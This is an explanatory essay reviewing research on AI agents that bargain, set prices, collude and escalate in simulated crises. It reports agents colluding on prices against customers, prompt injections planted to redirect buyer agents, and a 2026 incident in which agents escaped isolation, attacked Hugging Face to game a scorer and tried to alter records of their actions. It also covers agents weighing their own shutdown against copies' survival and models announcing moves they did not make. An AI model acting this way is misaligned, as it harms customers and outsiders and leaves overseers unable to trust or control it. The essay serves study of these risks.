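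The employees rated Opus's and Haiku's deals as almost equally fair, with averages of 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 meant that a deal was fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the set of deals Opus made and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that could easily be due to chance. A principal with a weaker agent may therefore not realize that it is losing money, and so have no reason to replace the agent. This weakens the premise that competition removes agents that perform badly.

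Telling an agent to bargain hard made little difference. Goods from sellers who had asked for aggressive tactics sold for about $6 more, but those sellers had also set much higher asking prices. Once Anthropic controlled for asking prices, the instruction had no statistically significant effect, and aggressive buyers did not pay less. The other agents could not see these instructions, unlike the rival in the quantity game, so they had less reason to back down.

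Anthropic did not measure how often the agents lied, but its examples show Opus getting better prices through ordinary bargaining. Opus offered a lab-grown ruby for $60, and competing buyers pushed the price up to $65. Haiku offered the same ruby for $40 and lowered the price to $35.

The agents said some false things, not always for gain. One, while arranging for its owner to spend a day with a colleague's dog, explained a late reply by saying it had been busy moving into a new place. Anthropic suspects that the agent, a Claude model, had slipped into the role of a person chatting online. Another agent's owner had asked it to talk like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck. While bargaining for a folding bike, it said it had walked until its boots had holes in them, and it got the bike for $10 less than the asking price. In a more serious market, inventing a hardship like that might count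 as manipulation.

The participants were colleagues, and at least one told Claude he did not want his coworkers to think of him as a haggler. Anthropic says it did not make the market especially competitive or adversarial. The results are therefore better evidence about the value of having a stronger agent than about how strangers' agents would treat each other.

### Whether deception pays

The agents in Vending-Bench Arena chose what to tell each other, but Li and colleagues' results don't show whether deceiving a rival was profitable. In two other experiments, researchers supplied the deception themselves and observed how well it worked.

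In *Magentic Marketplace*, a Microsoft-led project, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a market where agents looked for Mexican restaurants or building contractors for customers. A customer's agent searched a list, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents, received offers and paid for one. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, all fictional.

To test manipulation, Bansal and colleagues gave some businesses descriptions with fake awards, invented reviews or false warnings about food poisoning at competitors. Other descriptions contained prompt injections, here text disguised as instructions to the agent to choose that business.

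Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted virtually all of these manipulations. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of them, although the strongest prompt injection sometimes worked on Gemini. Prompt injections often led GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, to send every payment to the manipulative business. Fake awards and reviews also worked well on the two open models. All of these models are now old, but the differences between them suggest that how much a business gains from deception depends heavily on which model is buying.

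Answering quickly gave businesses a larger advantage than any lie did. Customers' agents accepted the first offer they received 60 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the model and market, and hardly ever chose the third. Bansal and colleagues estimate that answering first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. Businesses competing for such buyers would gain more from quick replies than from either honest quality or skilful deception.

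*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) tested deception in a market with repeated sales and reputations. Twelve sellers offered used cars to twelve buyers over 50 rounds. One dishonest principal controlled three, six or nine of the sellers and described poor cars as better than they were. Buyers learned a car's true quality only after buying it, and could then rate the seller. When a dishonest seller's rating fell below 0.3, the principal replaced that seller with one under a new name, whose rating started at 0.8.

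The dishonest sellers took a much smaller share of revenue than their share of the sellers. When they made up a quarter of the sellers, they took less than 5 percent of the revenue, and when they made up three quarters, they took 10 to 17 percent. These figures are for revenue, not profit, so deception could still have been profitable if poor cars cost less to supply, especially as sellers could take new names for free.

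Honest trade also suffered. As the number of dishonest sellers rose from three to nine, buyers' bids fell from about ten a round to about six. Honest sellers kept nearly perfect ratings while dishonest sellers' ratings fell to between 0.4 and 0.5, but buyers did not use this difference consistently. Karten and colleagues told buyers based on Gemini 3 Flash to check each car's price and description against the seller's reputation. When there were six dishonest sellers, this cut the dishonest sellers' share of revenue by about 30 percent.

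Agents can also ruin each other without deceiving anyone. In another of Karten and colleagues' markets, five firms sold the same product, which cost them $1 a unit, for up to 365 days. They could only set prices and buy stock, and each customer compared three firms and bought from the cheapest. When Gemini 3 Flash ran the firms, they undercut each other until they were selling below cost, and 87 percent went bankrupt as a result. The survivors then charged more than three times what the product cost them. With GPT-5.4, 67 percent went bankrupt.

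When competition was limited, no firm went bankrupt with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which settled on a price just under twice the cost. But more than 65 percent of firms went bankrupt with every model when customers could compare all five firms, even if all the firms had instructions never to sell below cost.

### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in ways that should affect how honest agents are:

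| | Vending-Bench Arena | Project Deal | Magentic Marketplace | Agent Bazaar's car market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Stakes** | Simulated profit | Real goods and money | Simulated purchases | Simulated purchases |
| **Repetition** | A year with the same rivals | A week among colleagues' agents | One-off purchases | 50 rounds, with ratings |
| **Instructions** | Make a profit | Follow the owner's wishes | Find the customer the best deal | Buyers seek good value; one principal deceives |
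| **Source of false claims** | The agents | The agents | The researchers | The researchers |

Agents in the Arena had less reason to protect their reputations with each other than one would expect from a year of repeated dealing. They earned their money from customers, who never saw the emails they sent to competitors. Those emails made up only 2.3 percent of their actions, so a rival that stopped trusting an agent could usually do it little harm, whereas a firm that lied to its main supplier would risk much more.

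In the Arena, the share of misaligned emails varied far more among models from the same developer than between the developers' averages. Those averages were 15.2 percent for Anthropic's models, 11.9 percent for Google's and 11.2 percent for OpenAI's. In Affonso's games, by contrast, the developer was the best predictor of cooperation.

One reason is that the same tendency can count as cooperation in a simple game and as misalignment in a market. An agent that readily cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma may also invite its rivals to keep prices high. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated more than any other model in Affonso's games, and much of its misaligned email in the Arena explicitly proposed collusion. Most of the other flagged emails contained false claims, which may depend more on how well a model keeps track of its transactions than on how readily it cooperates.

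Developers may also differ in ways that the Arena was too small to reveal. It included five models from Anthropic, four from Google and three from OpenAI. Anthropic's models varied so much that their average could easily be five or six percentage points too high or too low, which is more than the gap between Anthropic's average and either Google's or OpenAI's.

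## Cooperation between agents at the expense of others

Claude Opus 4.6 was cooperating openly with its rivals when it proposed price agreements in the Arena, but any agreement would have come at customers' expense. The pessimistic argument and the usual reply to it both leave out such cases because they cover only how agents treat each other. Repeated dealings and access to each other's information make cooperation safer for agents, but can also make it easier for them to harm outsiders.

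### Algorithms that learned to keep prices high

In 2020 the economist Emilio Calvano and three colleagues published the best-known experiment on collusion between pricing algorithms. They used Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error. Each algorithm kept a table that estimated how much profit each price would bring in the long run, given the prices both sellers had charged in the previous round. It usually chose the price with the highest estimate, but sometimes tried one at random. After each round it corrected the estimate for the price it had charged:

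new estimate = 0.85 × old estimate + 0.15 × (profit this round + 0.95 × best estimate for the next round)

The 0.95 is *d*, the weight on the next round. The algorithms could not communicate, and nothing in the formula refers to an agreement.

In Calvano's standard market, two sellers offer similar but not identical products that cost $1 per unit to make. The competitive price (the Nash equilibrium of a single round) is $1.47, and a monopolist that owned both sellers would charge $1.92. After hundreds of thousands of rounds, the algorithms typically settled on prices that gave them 70 to 90 percent of the extra profit a monopolist would earn.

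Retaliation can sustain such prices. Suppose 100 people consider buying in each round. If both sellers charge $1.80, each earns about $32.70 a round. A seller that cut its price to $1.61 would earn about $36.40 in that round. But if both sellers then charged the competitive price forever, each would earn about $22.30 a round. The seller that cut its price would gain $3.70 once and lose $10.40 in every later round, so the cut does not pay if *d* is at least 3.70/(3.70 + 10.40), or about 0.26.

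Calvano and colleagues found that their algorithms had learned a milder version of this threat. When the researchers forced one algorithm to cut its price for a single round, the other cut its own price in the next round, and both then gradually returned to the old level. The algorithm that made the first cut usually lost more than it gained.

Other algorithms often fail to collude. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) tested seven standard learning algorithms other than Q-learning in a harsher market where the cheapest seller gets every customer. Of the 21 pairings that left out an algorithm called UCB, 20 ended near the competitive price. UCB paired with itself stayed close to the highest price allowed. Q-learning also starts by pricing more or less at random, so a firm using it might lose money for a long time before the algorithm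 learned to collude.

### Language models that set prices

Language models can set sensible prices from the start. In 2024 Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer let agents based on GPT-4 set prices and keep notes between rounds. The instructions told each agent to maximise its own profit and did not mention collusion, but the agents still charged more than the competitive price. Rewording the instructions changed how much more they charged but did not bring the price down to the competitive level.

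Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, argue that this collusion depends on the agents being alike. They put pairs of agents in Calvano's market for up to 1,000 rounds without telling them how demand worked. Patient agents had instructions to use a *d* of 0.95, and myopic agents had instructions to consider only the current round. In one pairing, only one of two patient agents could see its rival's past prices. Keppo and colleagues ran each pairing ten times with a small DeepSeek-R1 model and five times with GPT-5-mini. These were the average prices in dollars:

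| | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| **Both patient** | 1.80 | 2.31 |
| **One patient, one myopic** | 1.62 | 2.00 |
| **Only one sees its rival's past prices** | 1.58 | 2.09 |
| **Both myopic** | 1.47 | 1.05 |
| **Both patient, told not to collude** | Not tested | 1.04 |

With the DeepSeek model, differences between the agents clearly helped customers, but the price still stayed above $1.47. In theory, one myopic agent should be enough to bring it down to that level.

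The GPT-5-mini results are weaker evidence that collusion is fragile than they look. Two patient agents charged more than a monopolist would and lost so many customers that, at the average price, each seller would earn only about $23.90 per 100 people, barely more than the competitive profit of $22.30. When one agent was myopic, the price fell to $2.00, but collusion became more profitable, because each seller would earn about $33.30 out of a possible $33.70 at that price.

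It is also unclear why hiding past prices helped. If a rival cut its price from $1.80 to $1.61, an agent that could not see the cut could still detect it and retaliate, because its own sales would fall from about 41 to 28 per 100 people. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, the agent without price data stayed at $1.60 when its rival tried to lead the price upwards. The rival then settled at $1.55 and took some of the other agent's customers.

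Keppo and colleagues also conclude that adding sellers breaks up collusion. Three patient DeepSeek agents charged $2.00 and four charged $1.63. Five never settled, and their lowest price ended at $1.51 on average. These prices are 36, 11 and 3 percent above $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. But the competitive price falls as sellers are added. The same demand formula gives about $1.37 for three sellers, $1.33 for four and $1.31 for five, so the prices were about 46, 23 and 15 percent above the competitive level. On that measure, four agents kept their prices as far above the competitive level as two did.

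Using different kinds of algorithm had a larger effect. When a patient DeepSeek agent faced a Q-learning algorithm, they never settled on a common price, and prices ended only 2 to 8 percent above the competitive level. The language model tried to invite cooperation by holding its price steady, but the Q-learning algorithm's price kept jumping. Pairing a larger DeepSeek model with a smaller one did not help customers in the same way. The two models took 458 rounds to settle instead of 195, but the smaller one learned to follow the larger one, and they ended at $1.78.

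Some evidence from real markets suggests that collusion requires similar sellers. Stephanie Assad and colleagues reported in 2024 that algorithmic pricing raised profit margins at German petrol stations only where all local competitors had adopted it. However, those algorithms were not language models, and competing stations may have used different ones.

### How the same model can compete or collude

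The price also depends on how a firm connects a model to the market. Bichler and colleagues tested several ways of doing this in a market where the cheapest seller gets every customer. In one, the agent set a price every round after reading a full record of recent rounds, including its rival's prices. When two such agents competed, customers kept only 15 percent of the total gains from trade.

In another arrangement, the agent read a summary of its own results every 25 or 50 rounds and assigned a probability to each possible price. Software then drew prices from those probabilities. Two of these agents soon moved close to the competitive price, and customers kept 95 percent of the gains.

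Bichler and colleagues changed one feature at a time in a market like Calvano's to find out which differences mattered. Asking the agents for probabilities instead of a single price left prices at the monopoly level. Hiding the rival's prices, or replacing the full record with a summary, roughly halved the gap between the agents' prices and the competitive price. Openness about past prices therefore helped the agents at their customers' expense.

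Hiding prices did not always restore competition. In one run, an agent that saw everything faced one that used a summary to choose probabilities each round. When both could see each other's prices, the first agent kept its price at the maximum of 0.36. The second matched that price in two thirds of the last 100 rounds. In the rest, it charged slightly less and won all the customers, which gave it 66 percent of the profit overall. Together they earned 98 percent of what a monopolist would.

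When Bichler and colleagues hid the first agent's price from the second, the average price fell to 0.26, still about twice the competitive level. The second agent could tell from its own sales that high prices remained profitable. The researchers ran each arrangement only once, so the exact figures mean little. But the example shows that an agent can compete for a larger share of the profits while helping to keep prices high.

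Firms may adopt language models for reasons unrelated to collusion. Against four standard algorithms, the agent that updated its probabilities every 25 rounds earned 71 to 72 percent of the profit, mostly by charging less while its rivals were still learning. A firm could therefore buy such an agent to compete harder. If its rivals did the same, the resulting price would depend on details that no firm had chosen with collusion in mind.

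### What competition law forbids

Competition law punishes explicit collusion, in which firms agree to keep prices high. Tacit collusion, in which each firm keeps its price high because it expects the others to do the same, is largely legal in the major economies. A common example is a petrol station that copies the price of the station across the road. Customers may lose as much from tacit collusion as they would from a secret agreement.

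*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), a position paper, argues that the law tolerates tacit collusion because people find it hard to sustain without talking. AI agents may find it much easier. The agents in the pricing experiments exchanged no messages, so there would be no agreement for a court to find. But if real firms' agents sent emails like those in Vending-Bench Arena, the emails could be evidence of explicit collusion.

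The law can also restrict information sharing. The US Department of Justice sued RealPage, which sells software that recommends rents to landlords, over its use of competitors' private data. The settlement targets the use of such data in pricing algorithms. Keppo and colleagues see their result on hidden prices as support for this approach. But many sellers post their prices publicly, and a rule about private data would not stop agents from reading them.

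A cautious firm might tell its agent not to collude. GPT-5-mini agents given this instruction priced below the competitive level, at $1.04, where each seller would earn only about $2 per 100 people, compared with $22.30 at the competitive price. A firm would have little reason to keep such an instruction, and Keppo and colleagues doubt that regulators could check whether it had. In the position paper's experiments, DeepSeek-R1 agents continued to collude even when the prompt forbade it. An instruction that prevents collusion with one model may therefore fail with another, while still giving the firm evidence of good intentions.

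The agents' written reasoning may not reveal whether they are colluding either. The position paper reports that DeepSeek-R1's reasoning could be steered towards very collusive or very competitive behaviour, and that another language model could not tell the difference from the text. It proposes requiring agents to pass behavioural tests before they make decisions that affect markets.

Critics could object that simulated markets leave out much of what makes collusion difficult, such as uncertain demand and new competitors. The position paper replies that real markets also have features that help firms collude, such as stable competitors and predictable seasons. Critics could also object that the proposal would hold machines to a stricter standard than people. The paper replies that a tolerance based on human limits should not extend to agents without those limits.

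Bichler and colleagues' results suggest that a model could pass the test with summarised data and then charge monopoly prices when given a full price history. Regulators would have to test the whole pricing system, including the data it receives, and repeat the test whenever the firm changed any part of it. They would also have to choose which rivals to test it against.

### Alliances that agents were free to refuse

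Pricing agents can collude without explicitly choosing to. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) gave agents an explicit choice. Groups of four agents played either a card game based on bluffing or a game in which they gathered apples and kept a shared river clean. An agent could accept a secret tool, either a private message channel or a set of strategic hints, and invite one other player to share it. Agents were told in the offer that the tool was unfair to the other players. The tool worked only if the invited player also agreed, and agents could refuse without penalty.

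Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools, the channel and the hints, at least 98 percent of the time. The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, always refused. But when the offer did not mention unfairness, Qwen2.5-72B accepted the channel 58 percent of the time and the hints 90 percent of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the channel 100 percent of the time and the hints 49 percent of the time. The newer models GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 also accepted when the wording was neutral.

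These figures probably overstate how willing agents would be to collude in business. Bluffing is central to the card game, so an agent might see a secret advantage as part of playing well. The instructions also affected the results, since GPT-4.1 accepted the hints every time when told to maximise survival and points, but only 14 percent of the time without that instruction. Claude's refusals are hard to interpret because it also turned down fair tools available to everyone.

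An agent willing to collude does not always form an alliance. GPT-4.1 invited Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 97 percent of the cases where it accepted the hints, and Claude refused every invitation. Only 3 percent of GPT-4.1's offers of hints therefore led to a working alliance. One agent that reliably refuses can protect outsiders, but only if the others keep choosing it as a partner.

### The Hugging Face incident

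In July 2026, agents cooperated on a much larger scale during a cybersecurity test at OpenAI. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other, and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

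Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. They still sought passing scores, and a general way to fool the automatic scorer would have helped all of them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. This was collusion in both senses used here, because it harmed an outsider and broke the rules of the test.

The agents divided up the work and developed conventions for avoiding clashes, though they still clashed sometimes. One agent sent roughly 10 percent of all assignments while it was active. Of the 533 agents that had been in contact with the group for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 percent joined in. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. At least one agent decided not to take part.

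Some agents risked or gave up their own runs to get information for the others. Other agents recruited volunteers for this, looking for agents with little budget left and sometimes pressing them hard. One recruiter argued that its target had no score left to lose and would save hundreds of others by helping.

That argument makes the sacrifices less remarkable. Many of the agents believed the scorer would disqualify them because they had already seen an answer they were supposed to find for themselves. An agent that expects to fail anyway gives up very little by ending its run early. Agents that gave up a good chance of passing would be stronger evidence of sacrifice, but METR's account does not establish how many there were.

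The agents were open with each other but secretive towards the people testing them. They shared what they learned, but at least 20 percent of those METR examined were clearly interested in altering the records of their own actions. They wanted to deceive the scorer, but according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. A company that relies on automatic checks could still be deceived.

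METR's investigators had six days at OpenAI to review about 1,300 transcripts, so they relied heavily on AI analysis, which they warn was often unreliable. A more basic limitation is that all the agents had the same principal. Most were also copies of one unreleased OpenAI model, and GPT-5.6 Sol was responsible for roughly 5 percent of the activity. The incident is therefore strong evidence that similar agents with similar tasks may cooperate without permission, but it provides little evidence about agents that represent rivals.

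### Why the agents helped each other

METR reports that agents expected the group's research to be useful and were generally inclined to help their "peers". Perrault and Wilder (2026) point out in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* that several motives could have produced the same behaviour.

The simplest explanation for this cooperation is that the agents shared goals. An agent that wanted a passing score might have joined the others out of self-interest, because it could use what hundreds of them discovered. Self-interest is a weaker explanation for an agent that ended its own run, since it could not use anything the others learned or receive a favour in return. That agent might still have wanted other agents to pass.

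Similarity may also have helped the agents cooperate because copies of a model can often guess what the others will do, such as where they will look for messages. An agent might also reason that its copies will make the same choice it does, as in the theory of cooperation between similar agents. Or the agents may have cared about each other's success for its own sake.

These explanations lead to different predictions. If an agent helps its copies only because they share its goals, it should stop when their goals conflict with its own. If it values their success as an end in itself, it should keep helping them even when this somewhat hinders its own goals.

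Perrault and Wilder tested three models in a simulated world where each agent had to earn credits to keep running. An agent paid 10 credits a round and, under the rules, would be shut down if its balance fell below zero. It chose between options that gave different amounts to itself and to another agent. The prompt's description of the other agent varied. For example, it could be a copy with the same history, a different model with similar goals, or a model that spent its spare credits on video games.

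The prompt normally said that the other agent would not learn of the choice. In some trials, it said instead that future partners would see the agent's past choices. In others, it said that the test would run many times and that success would be measured by a model's average number of credits. An agent that cooperated because its copies think alike should have cooperated with them more in those trials.

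GPT-5.6 Sol valued the other agent's credits as highly as its own if the prompt called that agent its "continuation" or its "fork", or said that the agent's goals were similar to Sol's. Sol was often willing to be shut down if its continuation would receive 10,000 extra credits, but almost never if a fork would receive them. The prompt described both as exact copies with the same history, so only the word was different. Perrault and Wilder take these results as evidence that Sol placed some value on agents it regarded as close to itself.

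Sol also gave more credits to other agents when future partners would see its choices, which suggests that reputation affected those choices. It gave less when the test was to run many times, even to its own copies under most of the ways they were described. This is evidence against the idea that Sol cooperated with its copies because they would reason as it did. The Chinese model GLM 5.3 behaved much like Sol.

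Claude Fable 5.1 was generous to nearly every agent. It valued other agents' credits as highly as its own, usually let itself be shut down to keep another agent running, and behaved much the same whether or not its choices were public. The main exception was that it was more willing to let the system shut down an agent that spent its credits on video games. When the test would be run many times, Fable also began to favour its own copies, which fits reasoning based on similarity.

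The experiment can't settle what happened in July. It did not include the main model involved in the incident, and the agents' credits and shutdowns were fictional. Perrault and Wilder also warn that small changes in how they presented the task could greatly change how current models behaved. The difference between "continuation" and "fork" is as much an example of this as evidence of a motive.

Agents' own explanations are not always a reliable alternative. Perrault and Wilder compared the models' choices with the reasons they gave. GLM's full reasoning was available, and it usually mentioned the motive that appeared to be changing the model's behaviour. Only summaries of Sol's reasoning were available, and these sometimes barely mentioned the motive. METR had access to full reasoning, so its account of the agents' motives deserves more weight than one based on summaries.

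### Agents of different makers and principals

Agents from different makers can collude. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 sought out Claude as a secret partner, and Fable was generous even to agents described as having different weights and a different history. Sol was more selective, but in some of its choices it treated a different model with similar goals almost as well as a copy of itself. If these tendencies last, whether agents cooperate may depend less on who made them than on what they believe about each other.

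Agents can also cooperate without sharing a principal. The pricing agents worked for rival sellers, and each could raise its own profit by helping to keep prices high, so they did not have to care about one another. Such collusion fits the pessimistic argument's premise that principals want advantage, but it harms customers instead of the other agent.

Sacrifice is different because an agent that gives up its own task to help a rival's agent benefits someone else's principal. No experiment here tested whether agents with real and conflicting duties would do this. Suppose the piano's buyer and seller both used copies of the same model. If the agents cooperated only when it served their tasks, the buyer's agent would keep trying to get a low price. If the buyer's agent valued the other copy's success for its own sake, it might agree to pay $900 because the seller's agent had asked for help.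 The agents would then be cooperating openly at the buyer's expense.

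## States, secrecy and simulated crises

A shopper or a firm can usually go to court if another party's agent cheats it. States have no court that can force a rival to keep its word, so the pessimistic argument should be strongest when agents act for governments. Political scientists studied this problem among human leaders long before anyone proposed involving AI agents. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) worked out the explanations that Clifton later applied to AI.

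### Why states miss bargains that would suit both

Suppose two countries, North and South, both claim something worth 100. If they fight, each has an even chance of winning all of it, and the war costs each 10. Fighting is therefore worth 50 − 10 = 40 to each, and both would prefer any split that gives each side between 40 and 60. Fearon proves that such a range always exists if war is costly, the prize is divisible and leaders do not enjoy gambling for its own sake.

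One reason states miss the range is that each knows things about its own strength that the other does not. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that North has secretly improved its army enough to win three wars out of four. A strong North would get 75 − 10 = 65 from fighting, so it would refuse an even split. A peaceful deal is still possible if North can convince South that it is strong, because South would get only 15 from a war and would do better to concede 65.

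Unfortunately, a North with an ordinary army would gain by saying the same thing. If South believed the claim, it would concede at least 65, and an ordinary North that told the truth could hope for 60 at most. South therefore ignores the claim. Suppose it can make one final offer:

- If South offers 65, North accepts whatever its strength, and South keeps 35.
- If South offers 40, an ordinary North accepts and South keeps 60, but a strong North fights and South gets 15. The average is 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 15 = 46.5.

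South makes the low offer and accepts a 30 percent risk of war. It would do so whenever it thought the chance of facing a strong North was below five in nine. The buyer and seller who hide their limits have the same problem, except that they risk losing a sale instead of starting a war.

Fearon's main example is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, so they made few concessions. Japan's chief of staff thought Japan had about an even chance of winning if it attacked at once, and Japan had far better intelligence about both armies. Sharing that intelligence might have persuaded Russia to compromise. But Russia had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and a convincing explanation of how Japan planned to win would have helped Russia stop it.

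States can make their claims more credible by doing something a bluffer would avoid, such as mobilising troops. In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister warned Germany that Russia would not tolerate military action against Serbia. German leaders had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg" and discounted the warning. Mobilisation was harder to dismiss because it made war more likely.

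### Promises that no one can enforce

States may also fight when neither has a secret. Suppose two countries dispute a prize worth 100, each loses 10 if they fight, and whichever attacks first wins 65 percent of the time. Attacking first is then worth 55 to each, and no division of the prize gives both of them 55. Peace fails once striking first raises the chance of winning above 60 percent, although both countries would still prefer an even split to a war. Repeated dealings do not help, because the victim of a first strike may be unable to retaliate.

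A shift in power can have the same effect. Suppose the prize is worth 100 a year for ten years, and a war would settle who gets it for all the remaining years. South's chance of winning is 50 percent now but will fall to 20 percent after the first year, and it would lose 10 by fighting at either time. War is worth 0.5 × 1,000 − 10 = 490 to South now, but would be worth only 0.2 × 900 − 10 = 170 next year, so North will have no reason to leave South more than 170 over the last nine years. Even if North gives up the entire first year's 100, South gets at most 270 by waiting, so it attacks now.

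Both would do better to share equally for ten years, which is worth 500 to each, but North cannot bind itself to keep sharing once it is strong. Fearon points out that in such cases the declining state fears an attack less than the peace it will have to accept later. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, applies this reasoning to AI, arguing that rivals might attack a state that was about to develop a superintelligent system.

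As in the Prisoner's Dilemma, greater honesty would not prevent either of these wars. Programs that read each other's code could bind themselves to share, but only if the programs controlled the armies instead of the generals.

### What inspectors learn besides compliance

Arms races are wasteful for the same reason as wars, and states could avoid them by agreeing to limits and letting each other check. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that fear of secret cheating, the usual explanation for why such agreements are rare, is incomplete. A state can prove that it is not building weapons by giving inspectors enough access, but that access may also show them how to attack it.

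Suppose that without an agreement, North and South each spend 15 on weapons, remain equally strong and split the prize evenly, which leaves each with 35. If they agreed not to arm, each would get 50. South will sign only if it can inspect North's bases, but inspections would reveal the layout of the bases.

If inspection raises South's chance of winning a war from 50 to 60 percent, war becomes worth 50 to South, and South will still accept an even split. If it raises the chance to 80 percent, war becomes worth 70 to South. South will accept no less than that, and North, left with at most 30, does better to refuse inspection and arm. Any access that raises South's chance above 75 percent makes the agreement worse for North than the arms race. Less intrusive inspections might be safe for North but too weak to catch North cheating.

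Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in three arms races that together account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over the past two centuries. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses. The most successful agreement of the period limited large warships, which rivals could count through ordinary espionage. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that each superpower could monitor from outside.

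In the third case, Iraq obstructed inspectors after the 1991 Gulf War even though, according to Coe and Vaynman, it had nothing to hide. Its government believed that the United States would use what the inspectors learned to help overthrow it. Other scholars put more weight on Iraq's doubt that sanctions would end even if it complied fully. On either account, Iraq's secrecy was poor evidence of a hidden weapons programme, and the governments that treated it as evidence of one were wrong.

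This limits unravelling between states. Unlike the seller of a good car, a state with nothing to hide may still have reason to stay silent, so its rivals cannot safely infer the worst from its silence.

### Whether AI agents would make agreement easier

AI might help by answering a question without revealing the data behind it. An AI inspector could examine every file and camera feed at a base, report only whether it had found a banned weapon, and then erase what it had seen. South's chance of winning a war would stay at 50 percent, and the agreement would hold.

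Physicists have already designed something similar without AI. In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to confirm that an object is a real nuclear warhead without learning its design. The host preloads detectors with a hidden pattern, the negative of the one that neutrons passing through a real warhead would produce. A real warhead fills in the negative, so every detector shows the same count, while a fake leaves a visible pattern. The inspector decides at random which detectors to use on the suspect object and which on a known warhead, so the host cannot prepare a set that would hide a fake.

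Such a test establishes that a declared object is what the host says it is, but not that the host has declared everything. An AI inspector has the same limitation, because it can only examine the data it receives. North would also have to trust that South had not built a secret channel into the inspector, and South would have to trust that North was not feeding the inspector old camera footage. They might both trust an inspector they had built together, or one run by a neutral country.

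No verification technique will help states that do not want an agreement. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* describes verification without espionage as a real challenge, but adds that rivals must first be open to a deal, and that they do not seem to be today.

AI agents are also harder to inspect than missiles. A state can copy an agent in seconds, so counting agents is pointless, and it can replace an approved model as soon as the inspectors leave. Full access to an agent would also give away more than a visit to a missile base, which reveals one target. With a copy of the agent's weights, a rival could run it thousands of times and look for situations in which it makes mistakes. The openness that program equilibrium requires is therefore especially dangerous for a state that expects to fight.

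Speed could make matters worse in two ways. Mobilising an army takes days, which gives leaders time to reconsider. Agents that exchange moves in seconds would remove that delay. A fast attack might also be over before the defender responded, which would increase the advantage of striking first and so shrink the range of stable bargains. An essay by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) describes a hypothetical case of two states' cyber agents, one attacking and one defending. The attacker learns that more aggressive intrusions succeed more often, and the defender learns that counterattacking protects its network better than waiting. Without human control, the agents could escalate the conflict even though neither government had chosen to.

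### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues ran an early test of how language models behave as states. They used five models, now long out of date, and had a single model control all eight fictional countries in each simulation. All five models escalated at times, and a few runs ended with the use of nuclear weapons.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a more detailed test with Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, making 21 games in total. The models led two fictional nuclear powers modelled loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had better technology and more warheads, and the other had a much larger army.

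In every turn, each model went through the same steps:

1. It assessed the situation, its own judgement and its rival's credibility.
2. It predicted the rival's next action.
3. It announced what it intended to do.
4. It chose an action in private, which could differ from the announcement.

The models picked from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on cities. Each action had a score that the models could not see, from −95 for surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. The country that acted more aggressively gained territory, and a large enough lead ended the game. Nuclear-level actions also carried a 5 to 15 percent risk of an accident that made them more severe, and only the country responsible knew it was an accident.

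Payne counted an action as matching the announcement if their scores were within 50 points:

| | Matched (%) | More aggressive than announced (%) | Less aggressive than announced (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 71.7 | 17.8 | 10.5 |
| **GPT-5.2** | 75.3 | 9.9 | 14.8 |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 50.0 | 24.2 | 25.8 |

According to Payne, Claude built trust when little was at stake and exploited it later. Its actions matched its announcements 84 percent of the time at low levels of escalation, but 70 percent of its mid-level actions and 60 percent of its high-level ones were more aggressive than announced. Some of that pattern comes from grouping the results by action, since an action near the top of the scale is more likely to exceed the announcement when most of the possible announcements are below it. Claude's written reasoning is better evidence of intent. In one game, it noted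 that its rival did not know a recent escalation had been accidental, and that this might provide cover for a deliberate one.

The 50-point margin is also very loose at the bottom of the scale. A country that announced a diplomatic protest (3 points) and then sent troops across the border (50 points) would count as having kept its word.

It is also unclear how much a false announcement could achieve. In Payne's fullest description of the rules, each country learns what its rival announced only in the next turn, along with what the rival actually did. If the game worked this way, a false announcement could not mislead a country about its rival's current move, although it could affect what the country expected later.

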